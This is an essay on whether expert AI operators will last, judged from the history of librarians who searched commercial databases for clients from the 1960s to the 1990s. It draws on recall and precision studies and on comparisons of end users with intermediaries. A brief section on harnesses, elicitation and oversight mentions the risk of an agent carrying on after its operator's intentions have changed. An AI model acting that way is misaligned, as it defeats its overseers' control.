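# Whether expert AI operators will persist, judged from the fate of database search intermediaries

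## Search intermediaries, AI operators and what it means to persist

A search intermediary was a trained person, usually a librarian, who searched computer databases for other people. From the late 1960s into the 1990s, this was the usual way to get information from a commercial database. A chemist or a company manager explained what they needed, the intermediary typed the commands, and the client received a printout. Then people began to search for themselves, and within about two decades the occupation had shrunk to a few specialist fields.

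Since 2020 a similar role has emerged around language models, the programs behind chat systems such as ChatGPT. Some people seem to get much better work out of these programs than others do, and companies have hired such specialists as prompt engineers. An AI operator, whatever the job title, is a person whose value lies in getting good work out of an AI system. Like the search intermediary, the operator stands between someone with a need and a machine that is powerful but awkward to use. The intermediary mostly disappeared once the machine became easier to use, and the operator may too. That depends on how similar the two roles are. It also depends on what counts as disappearing, because the intermediary's job, know-how and daily work did not all meet the same fate.

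### The database and the people on either side of it

An online database of the 1970s or early 1980s was a large file of records on a distant computer, which a searcher reached from a terminal over a telephone line. Tenopir (2008), in *Online Systems for Information Access and Retrieval*, explains that most of these records pointed to documents on library shelves. A typical record gave an article's author, title, journal and date, often with a short abstract. Roberts (1983), in *Online Information Retrieval*, an introduction for business readers, described rows of staff who worked through thousands of journals and keyed in a reference and abstract for every article. A few large services each offered dozens or hundreds of files. The best known was Dialog, which belonged to the aircraft maker Lockheed and had its own command language. Vendors charged for each minute the searcher stayed connected,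 a system called connect-time pricing. Roberts put the average at a little over a dollar a minute, and chemical patents at up to five dollars.

Roberts describes an investor in Columbus, Ohio, whom two inventors had nearly persuaded to back a new kind of car stereo that would play digital discs with a laser. On a lawyer's advice, the investor took the idea to a small search firm. In less than half an hour on Dialog, the firm found articles, conference papers and patents on the same machine, which Philips, Sony and Mitsubishi had been developing for years. The investor paid $32.60 for the time online, plus a consulting fee, and avoided putting $50,000 to $75,000 into the venture.

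The search firm in this story was the intermediary, and the investor was the end user, the person who needs the information. In universities, the intermediaries were mostly subject librarians. They learned the command languages of Dialog and its competitors and ran searches for staff and students, usually for a fee (Hewett, 1997, *The Future for Mediated Online Search Services in an Academic Institution*). Librarians call a search run for someone else a mediated search.

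The meaning of "end user" has changed. Tenopir quotes Marydee Ojala, editor of the trade magazine *ONLINE*, who recalled in 1986 that in the previous decade the end user was the person "for whom librarians did searches". Later the phrase came to suggest people who did their own. *Users, end‐users, and end‐user searchers of online information*, a historical overview, records that the industry was vague about whom it meant and used several definitions. In the broad sense that fits every period, the end user is whoever needs the result, whether or not they do the searching, or now the prompting, themselves.

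Typing commands was only part of the service that clients paid for. Spink, Goodrum and Robins studied transcripts of 40 real searches at Rutgers University, in which four experienced intermediaries worked with the client beside them. A search took 69 minutes on average, including 13 minutes before anyone connected to a database. The intermediaries asked their clients 1,557 questions, about 39 per search. Half were about which terms to search for and how to use them. One intermediary asked a client to explain what "insect adaptation to host plants" meant. The next largest group were about whether the records coming up were useful. Librarians call this kind of conversation, in which the searcher works out what the client needs, the reference interview. At Rutgers it continued during the search, and 59% of the questions came while the intermediary was online.

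### Boolean queries, recall and precision

The commands mostly expressed Boolean queries, which join terms with AND, OR and NOT and return every matching record, unranked. *Boolean retrieval* (Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, 2009) gives the example of searching Shakespeare for plays containing Brutus AND Caesar AND NOT Calpurnia. For each word, the computer holds a list of the plays that contain it. It finds the plays on both the Brutus and Caesar lists, then removes any on the Calpurnia list. Of the six plays in the example, *Antony and Cleopatra* and *Hamlet* remain. *Julius Caesar*, probably the play the searcher had in mind, is excluded because Calpurnia appears in it.

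Searching for a subject is harder than searching for a name, because authors have many ways of writing about the same thing. Mischo and DeSart, in *An End User Search Service with Customized Interface Software*, give the case of a reader who wants articles on numerical techniques in fluid dynamics on supercomputers. A good searcher splits this into three ideas and lists alternatives for each:

- numerical techniques OR numerical methods OR finite difference
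- fluid dynamics OR fluid flow OR supersonic flow
- supercomputers OR Cray OR Cyber 205

AND then joins the three lists, so that a record must contain at least one term from each. If the searcher forgets "Cray", the search will miss an article that names the machine but never uses the word "supercomputer", and nothing on the screen will show the omission. A search that is too broad at least returns visibly irrelevant records. Roberts once searched the US patent file for the word "sex" and got hundreds of records, the first of which was a method for making young trees flower early.

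Many databases eased the problem with a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of subject terms that indexers used to describe each record. This helped only searchers who knew the list. Ranked retrieval, which web search engines later made familiar, orders records by estimated relevance, so even a loose query puts useful ones near the top.

Two numbers describe how well a search has done. Precision is the share of the records found that are relevant. Recall is the share of all the relevant records in the database that the search finds. Suppose a file holds 100 records relevant to a client's question, and a search returns 50 records, of which 30 are relevant. Then

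precision = 30 / 50 = 60%

recall = 30 / 100 = 30%

The searcher can work out precision by reading the 50 records, but can't work out recall, which depends on the 70 relevant records the query missed. If the searcher adds some synonyms and the query returns 120 records, 60 of them relevant, recall doubles to 60% but precision falls to 50%. The second search looks worse to a client reading the printout.

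The Rutgers figures don't measure recall either. Clients judged 3,565 of the 6,225 records relevant or partly relevant, a precision of 57%, but these counts don't show how many relevant records the searches missed.

Estimating recall requires looking for relevant documents that the search missed, which is slow and expensive. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, did this for a collection of nearly 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. IBM's STAIRS system searched the full text of every document. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests, and two paralegals who knew both the case and the system turned them into queries. They revised each search until the lawyer declared in writing that it was good enough, which meant finding more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then drew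 random samples from parts of the collection likely to contain missed documents, and the lawyers judged these without knowing that they were samples.

Over the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. Their method could estimate only an upper limit for recall, so the true figure may have been lower. They attributed the low recall to the assumption that a user can foresee the exact words that relevant documents will contain. The lawyers were overconfident because they saw only the documents the search retrieved, most of which were relevant.

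The computer scientist Gerard Salton (1986) objected to their verdict on the system, arguing that such figures were typical of working systems and even represented a high order of effectiveness. His argument concerns whether anything better was available. It does not address the gap between the 75% the lawyers believed they had found and the 20% they had found, although the evidence for that gap comes from one lawsuit and one system.

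### Models, harnesses, elicitation and oversight

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces text in reply to text. The text a person gives it is called a prompt, and designing and testing prompts is called prompt engineering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts language models as general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks or be adapted to do so. A model can draft a contract, write a program or summarise records, whereas a database could only return the records that somebody had put into it. Users can ask a model in ordinary language, without first learning a command language.

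On its own, though, a model only produces text. To open files, run programs or send messages, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its context, tools, memory and checks. A model that works through a task step by step inside a harness is an agent. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, describes a coding agent as the model plus everything its builders put around it, and advises builders to change the harness after each mistake so that the agent cannot repeat it. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* argues that ability belongs to the model and harness together. A strong model can do badly on a long task if it lacks structured memory or a way to recover from errors, while a weaker one in a good harness can be more dependable. Building harnesses is skilled work for operators, but a good harness can also reduce the need for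 them by giving users the builder's know-how.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, especially in safety tests. (Spink and colleagues use the same word for an intermediary's questions to a client.) *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI provider as saying that elicitation involves further training on the ability in question, better prompts, several copies of the model working together, and whatever tools raise its performance most. The provider adds that testers should match the resources of the people they are worried about.

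The effort is necessary because different methods bring out different fractions of what a model can do, a finding that *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) draws from earlier elicitation studies. Testers are in much the same position as the lawyers with their printouts, because they can grade the answers the model gave but not those it would have given to a better prompt or with better tools. A failure may therefore only mean that the model was prompted poorly, although a success does prove that it has the ability.

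Oversight means checking, correcting and, if necessary, stopping what an AI system does. Some of it can be built into the harness. United Nations University recommends that institutions require explicit approval for certain actions, give an agent only the permissions its task needs, and make its actions interruptible and reversible. One of the risks it lists is that an agent carries on after its operator's intentions have changed. Database searching involved little comparable oversight. A bad search wasted some connect time and could badly mislead the client, but Dialog did not act on the results.

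### Occupation, skill and function

An occupation is a line of work with its own title and pay. A skill is something people do well or badly, and it can be used in any number of jobs. A function is work that someone or something must do for the result to come out right. The three often go together, but one can decline while another persists. Typing pools have closed, but almost everyone in an office types, so the occupation shrank while the skill spread. Lift operators have nearly disappeared, along with their skill at stopping a car level with the floor, but the function remains and is now performed by control machinery.

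Database searching is hard to define as an occupation because so many intermediaries were librarians with other duties. The service could therefore grow without creating a profession and fade without putting anyone out of work. In *The rise and fall of the medical mediated searcher*, Atlas (2000) read job advertisements in *MLA News* from 1961 to 1996 to test whether the growth of mediated searching led to posts for online searchers. According to Information Today, university librarians moved from intermediary searching to other roles.

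Manning and colleagues observe that information retrieval was once the work of reference librarians, paralegals and similar professionals, and that hundreds of millions of people now do it every day. These people may have learned the professionals' skill, or newer systems may require less of it, so widespread use doesn't show that most people search well.

The intermediary's job consisted of several tasks, and software could take over some of them. The program that Mischo and DeSart put into University of Illinois libraries in 1987 prompted users for their concepts and synonyms, supplied plurals, connected to the vendor, and combined, broadened or narrowed the sets of results without showing users any Boolean operators. Complex or comprehensive searches still needed a human intermediary.

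Some of the search intermediary's work existed only because of the machine. Nobody needs to know Dialog's commands, or plan a search offline to save money, once the commands and per-minute charges are gone. Settling what the client wants and judging whether the search has found enough were needed because of the client, so a better machine does not remove the need for them. The machine may do these tasks itself or leave them to the end user. It is also possible that no one does them, and that can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did with the lawyers in Blair and Maron's experiment.

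Whether AI operators will persist is therefore a separate question for the occupation, the skill and the functions, and each needs different evidence. Job advertisements and pay are evidence about the occupation. The skill persists if practised people keep getting better results than beginners from the same model, and it is losing its value if that gap closes as models improve. Judging the functions requires finding out who or what specifies the task, draws out the model's ability and checks the work, and what goes wrong when nobody does. All of that work could remain after the job title "prompt engineer" disappeared, and oversight could become indispensable without becoming a profession.

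## 1964 to 1981: why early databases needed a professional searcher

The National Library of Medicine, a US government library, indexed the world's medical journals for doctors and researchers. In 1964 General Electric finished building the library a computer system called MEDLARS, short for Medical Literature Analysis and Retrieval System. The library needed the system mainly to produce its printed index, but its staff could also use the same records to answer individual questions, which they called the demand search service.

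Doctors could not search MEDLARS themselves. Computers of the time stored large files on magnetic tape and processed them in batches. Roger Summit, the designer of Dialog, recalled in an interview that staff punched a group of queries onto cards, and the computer then read the tape one record at a time, comparing each record with the cards (Bjørner and Ardito, 2003, *Online Before the Internet, Part 1*). At the National Library of Medicine, a trained search analyst wrote the query, and the client received a printout, often weeks later. An analyst who had chosen a poor search term found out only when the results arrived.

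The analysts searched with the library's controlled vocabulary, the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). An article on heart attacks, for instance, went under "myocardial infarction". Jan Egeland indexed books with these headings in the late 1960s, when there were 8,323 of them. Egeland recalled in an interview, *Online Before The Internet, Part 7* (Bjørner and Ardito, 2004), that people who didn't know the vocabulary "couldn't find anything" and had to ask a reference librarian.

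### How well the analysts did

Wilfrid Lancaster evaluated the MEDLARS demand search service in 1966 and 1967. According to Rapp's *Excellence in Evaluation* (2008), this was the first time anyone had measured recall and precision in a large working database. Lancaster's *Evaluation of the MEDLARS demand search service* (1968) put average recall at about 58% and precision at about 50%.

The recall figure is an estimate, and there was little to compare it with because nobody had tested another large system so thoroughly. Blair and Maron's later figure of 20% came from lawyers' documents without subject headings and was estimated differently, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure the value of an analyst. Still, the MEDLARS analysts missed about two relevant articles in five, despite their training and a vocabulary that indexers had applied to every article. Untrained doctors would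 probably have missed more, but the evaluation did not test that. Clients needed the analysts because they had no other way to search the file, which doesn't show that the analysts searched well.

### From tape to terminal

Summit came to Lockheed in 1960 for a summer job. In 1964 the company bought one of the first IBM 360 computers, and Summit saw a chance to replace tape runs with a system that replied while the searcher waited. The space agency NASA had the largest file Summit knew of, 300,000 citations. Its information chief, Mel Day, was unimpressed at first. He said a couple of dozen people came in every week claiming that their programs could do "everything but read my mind". Summit then proposed a trial on the full file. NASA paid for it, and also paid another company, Bunker-Ramo, to run a parallel trial that came to nothing.

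In 1967 NASA invited bids for a permanent system and listed 20 requirements. Dialog already met 19 of them. Lockheed won the contract and kept the rights to the software. It then installed similar systems for the Atomic Energy Commission and for Europe's space research organisation.

Its next customer, the US Office of Education, wanted to search ERIC, its file of education literature, but did not want to run a computer. It paid Lockheed to hold the file and let the Office's centres connect by leased telephone line. The first centre to connect was at Stanford University. *An Interactive Information Retrieval System* (Timbie and Coombs, 1969) contains case studies of searches with Dialog on the ERIC file. Summit preferred this arrangement to installing systems because a service brought in money every month, whereas an installation contract ended. In 1972 Tymshare's new commercial network let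 customers reach Dialog without a leased line, and Lockheed opened the service to anyone who would pay.

Its first rival came from System Development Corporation (SDC), an offshoot of the research organisation RAND. SDC had written search software for the Air Force and the National Library of Medicine. In 1970 the library used it to open AIM-TWX, a small online service for medical libraries and teaching hospitals, with about 130,000 records. A year later the library extended AIM-TWX into MEDLINE, which covered the full range of MEDLARS documents.

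Carlos Cuadra of SDC wanted to sell other databases in the same way, using SDC's ORBIT software. He sent a questionnaire to about 7,000 users of government technical reports to find out whether anyone would buy. About 70 replied, and most of them said they didn't know or didn't much care. Cuadra locked the results in a drawer and told SDC's managers to start the service anyway, which they did in January 1973. One copy of the questionnaire had meanwhile reached Lockheed's library. Summit took it to Lockheed's managers as proof that a competitor was coming, and they approved the commercial launch of Dialog.

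The questionnaire was poor market research, as Cuadra suspected, because hardly anyone who received it had seen an online search. But it suggests that scientists and engineers were not asking for their own terminals. Librarians were more interested, and the history of the third service, Bibliographic Retrieval Services (BRS), shows how much they shaped the business.

BRS grew out of a network that the medical librarian Irwin Pizer set up at the State University of New York in 1968. Egeland, who became its director, told Bjørner and Ardito that the original idea was for doctors and researchers to come into the library and search without going through a reference librarian. In practice library staff did searches, met every year as the users' group, and asked for new databases such as *Biological Abstracts*. In 1976 the university decided to close the network, after complaints that a public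 body was competing with private firms. The librarians worked out what their monthly hours would cost at Lockheed's and SDC's rates and found they could not afford to move. So they persuaded Egeland and a former colleague, Ron Quake, to start a company, and 23 of them signed contracts in advance. Egeland and Quake borrowed from a bank against the contracts and their two cars.

### One search, from question to printout

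Susanne Bjørner, one of the two interviewers, had been a searcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the researcher and the librarian worked as a team. Bjørner and Ardito's *Online Before the Internet, Part 4* describes a graduate student who came in and asked for everything on the word "stress". Bjørner asked whether this meant psychological stress, stress on building materials or biological stress. Another client wanted articles on sandwich board, and Bjørner pictured a cafeteria before learning that it was a construction material. Summit called this stage "search negotiation" and thought it both an art and a skill. Library textbooks call it the reference interview, and, as with the sandwich board, the searcher often learned as much from it as the client did.

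Suppose the student wanted to know about stress among nurses. The searcher next had to choose a database. Medical, psychological and educational databases might all hold something relevant, and each had its own subject terms and price. Tenopir reports a count of 301 databases in 1975, and thinks a searcher in 1973 could conceivably have known the characteristics of every database then available online. Few clients would have known of more than one or two. The searcher might begin this student's search with *Psychological Abstracts*.

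Before connecting, the searcher looked up the topic in the database's printed list of subject terms and wrote down likely search words, including ones that might appear in titles or abstracts. Some databases could be searched only by their official terms, but Dialog's users could also search ordinary text. One group of Dialog's designers had wanted to index only the official terms and another wanted to index ordinary text. Summit told them to do both because people search in different ways.

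Once online, the searcher used the SELECT command to find every record that contained a word. Dialog stored the result as a numbered set, reported how many records it held, and let the searcher combine it with others. The student's search might run like this, with invented counts:

| Set | Step | Records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SELECT nurses | 2,100 |
| 2 | SELECT stress | 8,400 |
| 3 | SELECT burnout | 300 |
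| 4 | Combine sets 2 OR 3 | 8,500 |
| 5 | Combine sets 1 AND 4 | 140 |
| 6 | SELECT set 5, titles only | 35 |

Set 4 is smaller than sets 2 and 3 added together because 200 records contain both words. Set 5 holds the records that mention nurses and either form of the problem. In the last step, the searcher adds "/ti" to the set number to keep only records with the search words in their titles. Summit liked to use this step in demonstrations because the audience could see at once why each article had come up. It also discards 105 records, some of which would be useful. For example, it would discard an article titled "Emotional exhaustion on an intensive care ward".

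The searcher then displayed a few records and asked the student about them. If they were mostly about student nurses facing exams, the searcher could go back to set 5 and exclude those, without starting again. If a word produced suspiciously few records, the searcher could use the EXPAND command to list the neighbouring entries in the index, where misspellings often showed up. One supplier wanted to withdraw its database because EXPAND exposed its errors. When the student was satisfied, the searcher ordered the full records, which the vendor printed overnight and posted.

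Keeping every set used a lot of computer memory, which was very expensive then, and Summit had to overcome resistance to it. He compared searching to driving in a nail, which takes either one very hard blow or repeated taps. The MEDLARS analysts, who used punched cards, had only one attempt at a search. Online searchers could refine theirs in steps, though someone had to pay for the time each step took.

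### Planning a search

Textbooks and training courses taught searchers several standard strategies. The best known is building blocks, which uses one set of synonyms for each concept, as in the earlier search on supercomputers. The search on nurses is a smaller example, with one block for nurses and another for stress and burnout. The method is easy to check and good for recall if each block is complete, but an unnecessary block will exclude relevant records.

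With successive fractions, the searcher starts with one broad set and narrows it until it is small enough to read. From the 8,500 records on stress or burnout, the searcher might keep those on nurses, then those in English, then those from the last five years. This suits a vague request, because the searcher can stop narrowing at any point. But each step can remove records the client would have wanted, and nobody reviews what was removed.

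Pearl growing works in the opposite direction, starting from one article the client already knows is relevant. The searcher finds its record, notes the subject terms the indexers gave it and any telling words in the title, and searches for those. The searcher then takes more terms from the new results and repeats the process until nothing new appears. A student with one good article on nurses' burnout could discover that the indexers filed such work under "occupational stress", a phrase the student might never have typed. But if the first article is unusual, the search may end up on the wrong subject.

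Working searchers mixed these methods. Ardito told Summit that some people started typing straight away while others, after years of practice, still wrote out their whole strategy first. Ardito usually built one complicated set and took it apart if it returned too much. The methods were not very difficult to understand, but it took practice to choose well among them and to notice from a few counts and titles that a search was going wrong.

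### What the client was paying for

A client who wanted to search alone first needed a terminal. When SDC demonstrated online searching to teachers and education officials around 1969, its staff brought a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter connected to a telephone line, which was so bulky that they had to ship it in two boxes. It printed six to ten characters a second. Terminals became smaller and faster during the 1970s, but few scientists could justify having their own, whereas a library could share one among hundreds of clients.

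Commands differed between services. To find "library", "libraries" and "librarian" together, a searcher typed "librar" followed by a question mark on Dialog, a colon on ORBIT and a dollar sign on BRS. Summit agreed that the early systems differed a good deal in structure, although Dialog routinely copied rivals' good features. Vendors ran training courses, and the National Library of Medicine expected people to take its course before searching MEDLINE.

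Learning all this was worthwhile only for people who searched often. If it took 20 hours to learn one service reasonably well, a chemist who ran four searches in the first year would spend five hours of learning per search, while a librarian who ran 400 would spend three minutes. The chemist would also forget the commands between searches.

Connect-time pricing made the difference larger. Summit traced it to a late-night conversation at a conference in 1971 with Dick Kollin, who owned a general science database called Pandex, about how Lockheed should pay for the data. Summit remembered wanting to pay by the hour while Kollin wanted to be paid by the item. Kollin, who was present when Summit told the story, said that charging by the hour had been his own idea. Either way, Lockheed paid its suppliers a share of what customers spent and did not have to pay perhaps $50,000 in advance for a year's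 lease, which Summit's managers would never have approved.

That arrangement protected Lockheed, and it put the cost of hesitation on whoever was at the keyboard. At a dollar a minute, slightly less than the average that Roberts published in 1983, the search on nurses costs:

- $15 for an experienced searcher who finishes in 15 minutes
- $45 for a beginner who needs 45 minutes to do the same thing
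- $75 and $225 respectively in the chemical patents file, at five dollars a minute

Printing at the terminal was expensive too. If each of the 35 final records runs to 1,500 characters, printing them all at 30 characters a second, a usual speed for terminals in the late 1970s, takes about 29 minutes. That costs $29, nearly twice as much as the search. The teletype of 1969, at its top speed, would have taken almost an hour and a half. This is why searchers had the vendor print long lists overnight, and some wrote out every command before connecting.

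A professional didn't always make a search cheap. The Rutgers searches averaged about 56 minutes online because the intermediaries spent much of that time discussing results with their clients. At Roberts's rate, a search that long would have cost $56 or more. Beginners also worried that they could not tell in advance what they would spend. SDC's managers, used to military contracts worth millions, at first insisted that every customer commit to $500 a month. Cuadra gave $23.89 as an example of what a single search might bring in. At that price, a library would have had to run 21 searches a month to use up its minimum, and librarians new to the service had no idea whether they would run two. Cuadra needed three months to persuade the managers to drop the requirement.

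Summit responded by charging Dialog customers no minimum and no monthly fee. BRS later competed on price, and Summit recalled it advertising a base rate of perhaps $10 or $15 an hour without making clear that the database owners' royalties were extra. That is a rival's recollection, but it suggests that an experienced intermediary could also work out the full cost of a search for a client.

### A skill that employers asked for

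By the later part of this period, employers had begun to list Dialog searching ability as a requirement in job postings. When that happened, Summit recalled, "we thought that online had arrived". Applicants also began to list Dialog experience on their résumés.

Summit went further and said that online searching had created a new profession of librarians. When Ardito asked whether it was a different profession or a specialised part of the old one, Summit hesitated and wondered whether it was "just a tool". Research librarians had always looked things up for people and now did so with a computer. Summit eventually decided that computers and huge databases together had changed what librarians could do so much that it amounted to a difference in kind.

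The job postings better fit the more modest answer. They listed Dialog as one requirement among several, so employers wanted a librarian who could search. Such requirements later became rarer.

### Lancaster's case against the intermediary

Lancaster had measured the analysts' work more closely than anyone, and in 1972 he published the view that researchers should do their own searching. Tenopir traces this view to the detailed studies of MEDLARS and other early systems. One of them, a 1971 evaluation of AIM-TWX, examined direct use by end users, as Rapp notes. Others met the idea with what Tenopir calls "scorn or trepidation". Many end users did not believe in it either. Even so, Lancaster's 1973 textbook with Emily Fayen became a standard work in library schools, where many of its readers hoped to become intermediaries.

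Lancaster also preferred ranked retrieval to Boolean queries, which were hard for most people to write. With a ranked list, users could stop reading when they had enough. Ranking also strengthens his case for researchers doing their own searches, because they know better than any intermediary which articles are useful, and using a ranked list depends more on that knowledge and less on skill with commands. But commercial services of the 1970s such as Dialog sold Boolean searching by the minute, so the sceptics had a reasonable case that doing their own searches would be expensive for researchers, even if Lancaster was right that they were able to.

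Law was the field where end users did search for themselves. Mead Data Central launched its legal service, LEXIS, in 1973 and sold it to lawyers. Its software, which Richard Giering had developed with Air Force support, searched the full text of court decisions. Lawyers could look for words near one another, such as "breach" close to "contract", without learning a list of subject headings. Summit credited Giering with inventing this technique. The company supplied its own terminals, with keys labelled for common commands, and law firms could often pass the charges on to their clients.

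LEXIS removed most of the obstacles that sent chemists to the library. Lawyers had a terminal in the office and one command language to learn, and someone else paid for their time online. They also had to read the cases themselves, and they searched often enough to remember how. This supports Lancaster's view that the need for an intermediary depended on how companies designed and sold their systems. It is less useful as evidence about search quality, since lawyers' willingness to search does not show how many relevant cases they found. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study badly misjudged how much relevant material their searches had found, even though paralegals ran the searches.

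Elsewhere the intermediary's position hardly changed until the early 1980s, when personal computers became widely available and vendors began to sell simpler services to the people whose searches librarians had been doing.

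## 1982 to 1994: end users are offered the databases and tested against professionals

In 1982 Dialog opened Knowledge Index and BRS opened BRS/After Dark, both cheap services for people who wanted to search for themselves on a personal computer. Over the next decade other companies and the National Library of Medicine released products that each removed some of the obstacles that had sent people to a librarian. Meanwhile, researchers tested whether people who searched alone did as well as those who asked a professional.

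### Evening rates, menus and forms

Knowledge Index mainly lowered the price. Customers paid $24 an hour (40 cents a minute) for any database, with no extra charge for printing references. The beginner whose 45-minute search cost $45 at a dollar a minute could now do it for $18, and could check the running cost at any time. But customers could search only in the evenings and at weekends, and at first they had just ten databases. They still typed commands, though simpler ones than Dialog's, until menus arrived in 1988.

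BRS/After Dark opened with eight databases and a menu system. Ankeny (1989), in *Mediated searching on end-user systems*, points out that both products were cut-down versions of the professional systems, so customers still had to understand Boolean logic and know how the databases differed.

In 1984 Dick Kollin, whose Pandex had been one of Dialog's first databases, launched EasyNet, a menu-driven gateway to Dialog, BRS, ORBIT and other services. In the early version, the software chose which service to search, and customers could not choose for themselves. Summit had joined on condition that Dialog's share of EasyNet's traffic matched its share of online searching in general, so the software's choices had to maintain that share.

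Donald Lindberg, who became director of the National Library of Medicine in 1984, wanted doctors to be able to search MEDLINE without knowing how to log on, what commands to type or which MeSH terms to use. The library adapted a prototype by Davis McCarn, who had earlier directed the development of MEDLINE, and released it in 1986 as Grateful Med, for about $25. According to Dorsch, Faughnan and Humphreys in *Grateful Med*, users filled in a form on their own computer, with spaces for author, title and subject. The program connected to the library only when the query was ready, so users could take as long as they liked to think. When they marked the useful results, the library's computer suggested MeSH terms for another attempt, much as a librarian did in pearl growing. The average search cost $2, according to *The Way We Were*, a text from the National Library of Medicine.

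CD-ROM removed the charge for each search, because a library paid a flat subscription for a database on disc and let people search it for as long as they liked. Publishers produced the discs even though Lindberg thought CD-ROM was a dead end, since the discs were always out of date and the National Library of Medicine could not learn anything from the people using them. *Performances of 27 MEDLINE systems tested by searches with clinical questions* compared 14 versions of MEDLINE on CD-ROM with 13 online. The researchers had to translate each doctor's search to suit each system, so a searcher who moved between libraries might still have to learn a new system.

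### Why few people searched for themselves

Summit told Bjørner and Ardito that he had agreed to work with EasyNet because "Dialog was not reaching end users". Ankeny, writing seven years after the evening services opened, reported that modem sales and the number of active end users were below expectations. Grateful Med did better than most, selling more than 6,500 copies in 20 months. The number of individuals with access codes for the library's system rose from 630 in 1985 to at least 9,000 in 1987, but the library hoped to reach hundreds of thousands of health professionals.

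Equipment was one reason. A doctor needed a personal computer, a modem and a good telephone line, and early modems did not correct errors, so noise on the line could put stray characters into the results. Between 1990 and 1992 the library paid for 58 projects to take Grateful Med to hospitals and clinics that had poor access to information. Librarians drove out with portable computers that weighed twenty pounds and hundreds of feet of telephone and extension cord. At many of the places they visited, the project's computer was the only one available for searching. Grateful Med was meant to let people search without an intermediary, but often someone in the medical records office learned the program and then searched for everyone else.

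Even with the equipment in place, most doctors did not search often. *Online access to MEDLINE in clinical settings* (Haynes, McKibbon and colleagues, 1990) describes a trial that put computers with Grateful Med in the wards and clinics of a university medical centre, offered staff a two-hour class and made searching free. Of the 158 participating clinicians, 81% searched, at an average of 2.7 searches a month. At about 32 searches a year, a doctor still had few searches in which to benefit from the effort of learning even a simpler system.

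Librarians also used the evening services themselves. The Business Library at Ohio State University, the site of Ankeny's study, could not spare staff to teach students to search, so from 1984 its librarians ran students' searches for them on Knowledge Index and BRS/After Dark. A search on Knowledge Index cost $1.91 on average, and Ankeny estimated that the same search would have cost $12.51 on Dialog. The library's searches rose from ten a month in the first year to eighty a month in the first half of 1987. The low prices that vendors had set to attract end users increased mediated searching, at least here.

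### Searching alone or with a librarian

Researchers had started comparing end users with intermediaries before any of these products existed. Deschatelets's *Vers une utilisation plus rationnelle des mediateurs dans la recherche bibliographique en-ligne* reports a 1979 experiment at six Canadian universities, companies and government libraries. Each of 34 clients had a day's training and brought three questions. They searched one alone, handed one to an intermediary and worked on one with an intermediary beside them, for a total of 102 searches. Clients rated the difficulty of their questions, and there was no sign that they had kept the easy ones for themselves.

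| Who searched | Client satisfaction | Average cost of a search |
|---|---|---|
| Client alone | 81.2% | $55.81 |
| Client and intermediary together | 79% | $96.32 |
| Intermediary alone | 70.9% | $52.51 |

The costs include everyone's time as well as the vendor's charges. Deschatelets concluded that clients with some basic training, and someone to consult when necessary, could search as effectively as intermediaries and at about the same cost. The comparison slightly favors the clients because it leaves out the cost of their day of training. Someone who searched three or four times a year would probably have saved money by delegating.

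Clients were least satisfied when an intermediary searched without them, yet those searches had the highest precision, 42.1%, and needed the least time online for each relevant reference. Besides the quality of the list, clients may have been rating how much they enjoyed being in control, or how confident they felt about results they had watched appear. The experiment did not measure recall, so it can't show which kind of search missed the largest share of relevant references.

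Marcus (1983), in *An experimental comparison of the effectiveness of computers and humans*, measured recall in a test of CONIT, an experimental program that helped people search four retrieval systems. Sixteen people who had never used CONIT or any of the four systems searched 20 topics with no human help, then searched the same topics with an expert intermediary. Results varied by topic, but on the whole people using CONIT alone found slightly more of the relevant material and took longer. Under connect-time pricing, the extra time cost money. Still, by 1983 a program could do roughly as well as a human expert on some searches, at least in the laboratory.

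Sullivan, Borgman and Wippern (1990), in *End‐users, mediated searches, and front‐end assistance programs on Dialog*, asked whether such a program was necessary. They trained 40 doctoral students to search either the ERIC or the Inspec database. Some learned Dialog's own commands, and others learned a menu program called Sci-Mate. Each then searched for material on their own research topic. A skilled librarian did the search for 20 other doctoral students.

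The students who searched for themselves found as many relevant references as the librarians did. Their lists were shorter and had higher precision, and they were no less satisfied. The menus did not affect the quality of the results, and the students who learned the commands needed less training. This counts against the idea that end users mainly needed an easier interface. But these students knew their topics well, and the researchers had assigned each of them a single database, so they never had to choose a database, as intermediaries did.

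### Doctors against librarians

Doctors on the wards did much worse than the doctoral students. Haynes and colleagues had reference librarians repeat the searches for a sample of their clinicians' questions. The clinicians found 55% as many relevant articles as the librarians, and 50% more irrelevant ones. If a librarian's search found 20 relevant and 20 irrelevant articles, a clinician's search at those rates would find 11 relevant and 30 irrelevant, and precision would fall from 50% to 27%.

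Of the clinicians' searches about a patient's problem, 47% affected a clinical decision, often on the basis of what Haynes and colleagues called "scanty information". So a poor search could still change a patient's treatment.

The same group also tested whether experience closed the gap. *How good are clinical MEDLINE searches?* (McKibbon, Haynes and colleagues, 1990) compared 104 searches by novices, who had taken a two-hour class and practised for an hour on Grateful Med, with independent searches of the same questions by a clinician with search experience and a librarian. Specialists who had done none of the searches rated the articles for relevance. The librarians beat the novices on both recall and precision. They beat the experienced clinicians only on precision, with equivalent recall.

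The least expected result was how little the three searches had in common. Only 20% of the relevant articles turned up in more than one of them. To see how low recall must have been, suppose that every one of those shared articles had appeared in all three searches. The other 80% appeared in one search each, so the average search found

(3 × 20% + 80%) / 3 = 47%

of the relevant articles that the three had found between them. The real figure must have been lower still, because some of the shared articles were probably in only two searches, and because there were presumably other relevant articles that nobody found. Librarians did better than this average and novices did worse, but a doctor who badly needed everything on a question would have gained more from having two people search it separately than from choosing the better searcher.

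### What the lawyers could not see

A doctor who found eleven useful articles could not tell that a librarian would have found twenty. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study also did not know what they were missing when they accepted searches that had found about a fifth of the relevant documents. Paralegals ran those searches, and one possible explanation was that they did not fully understand what the lawyers wanted. A lawyer who searched in person could look at the documents as they came up and change the query.

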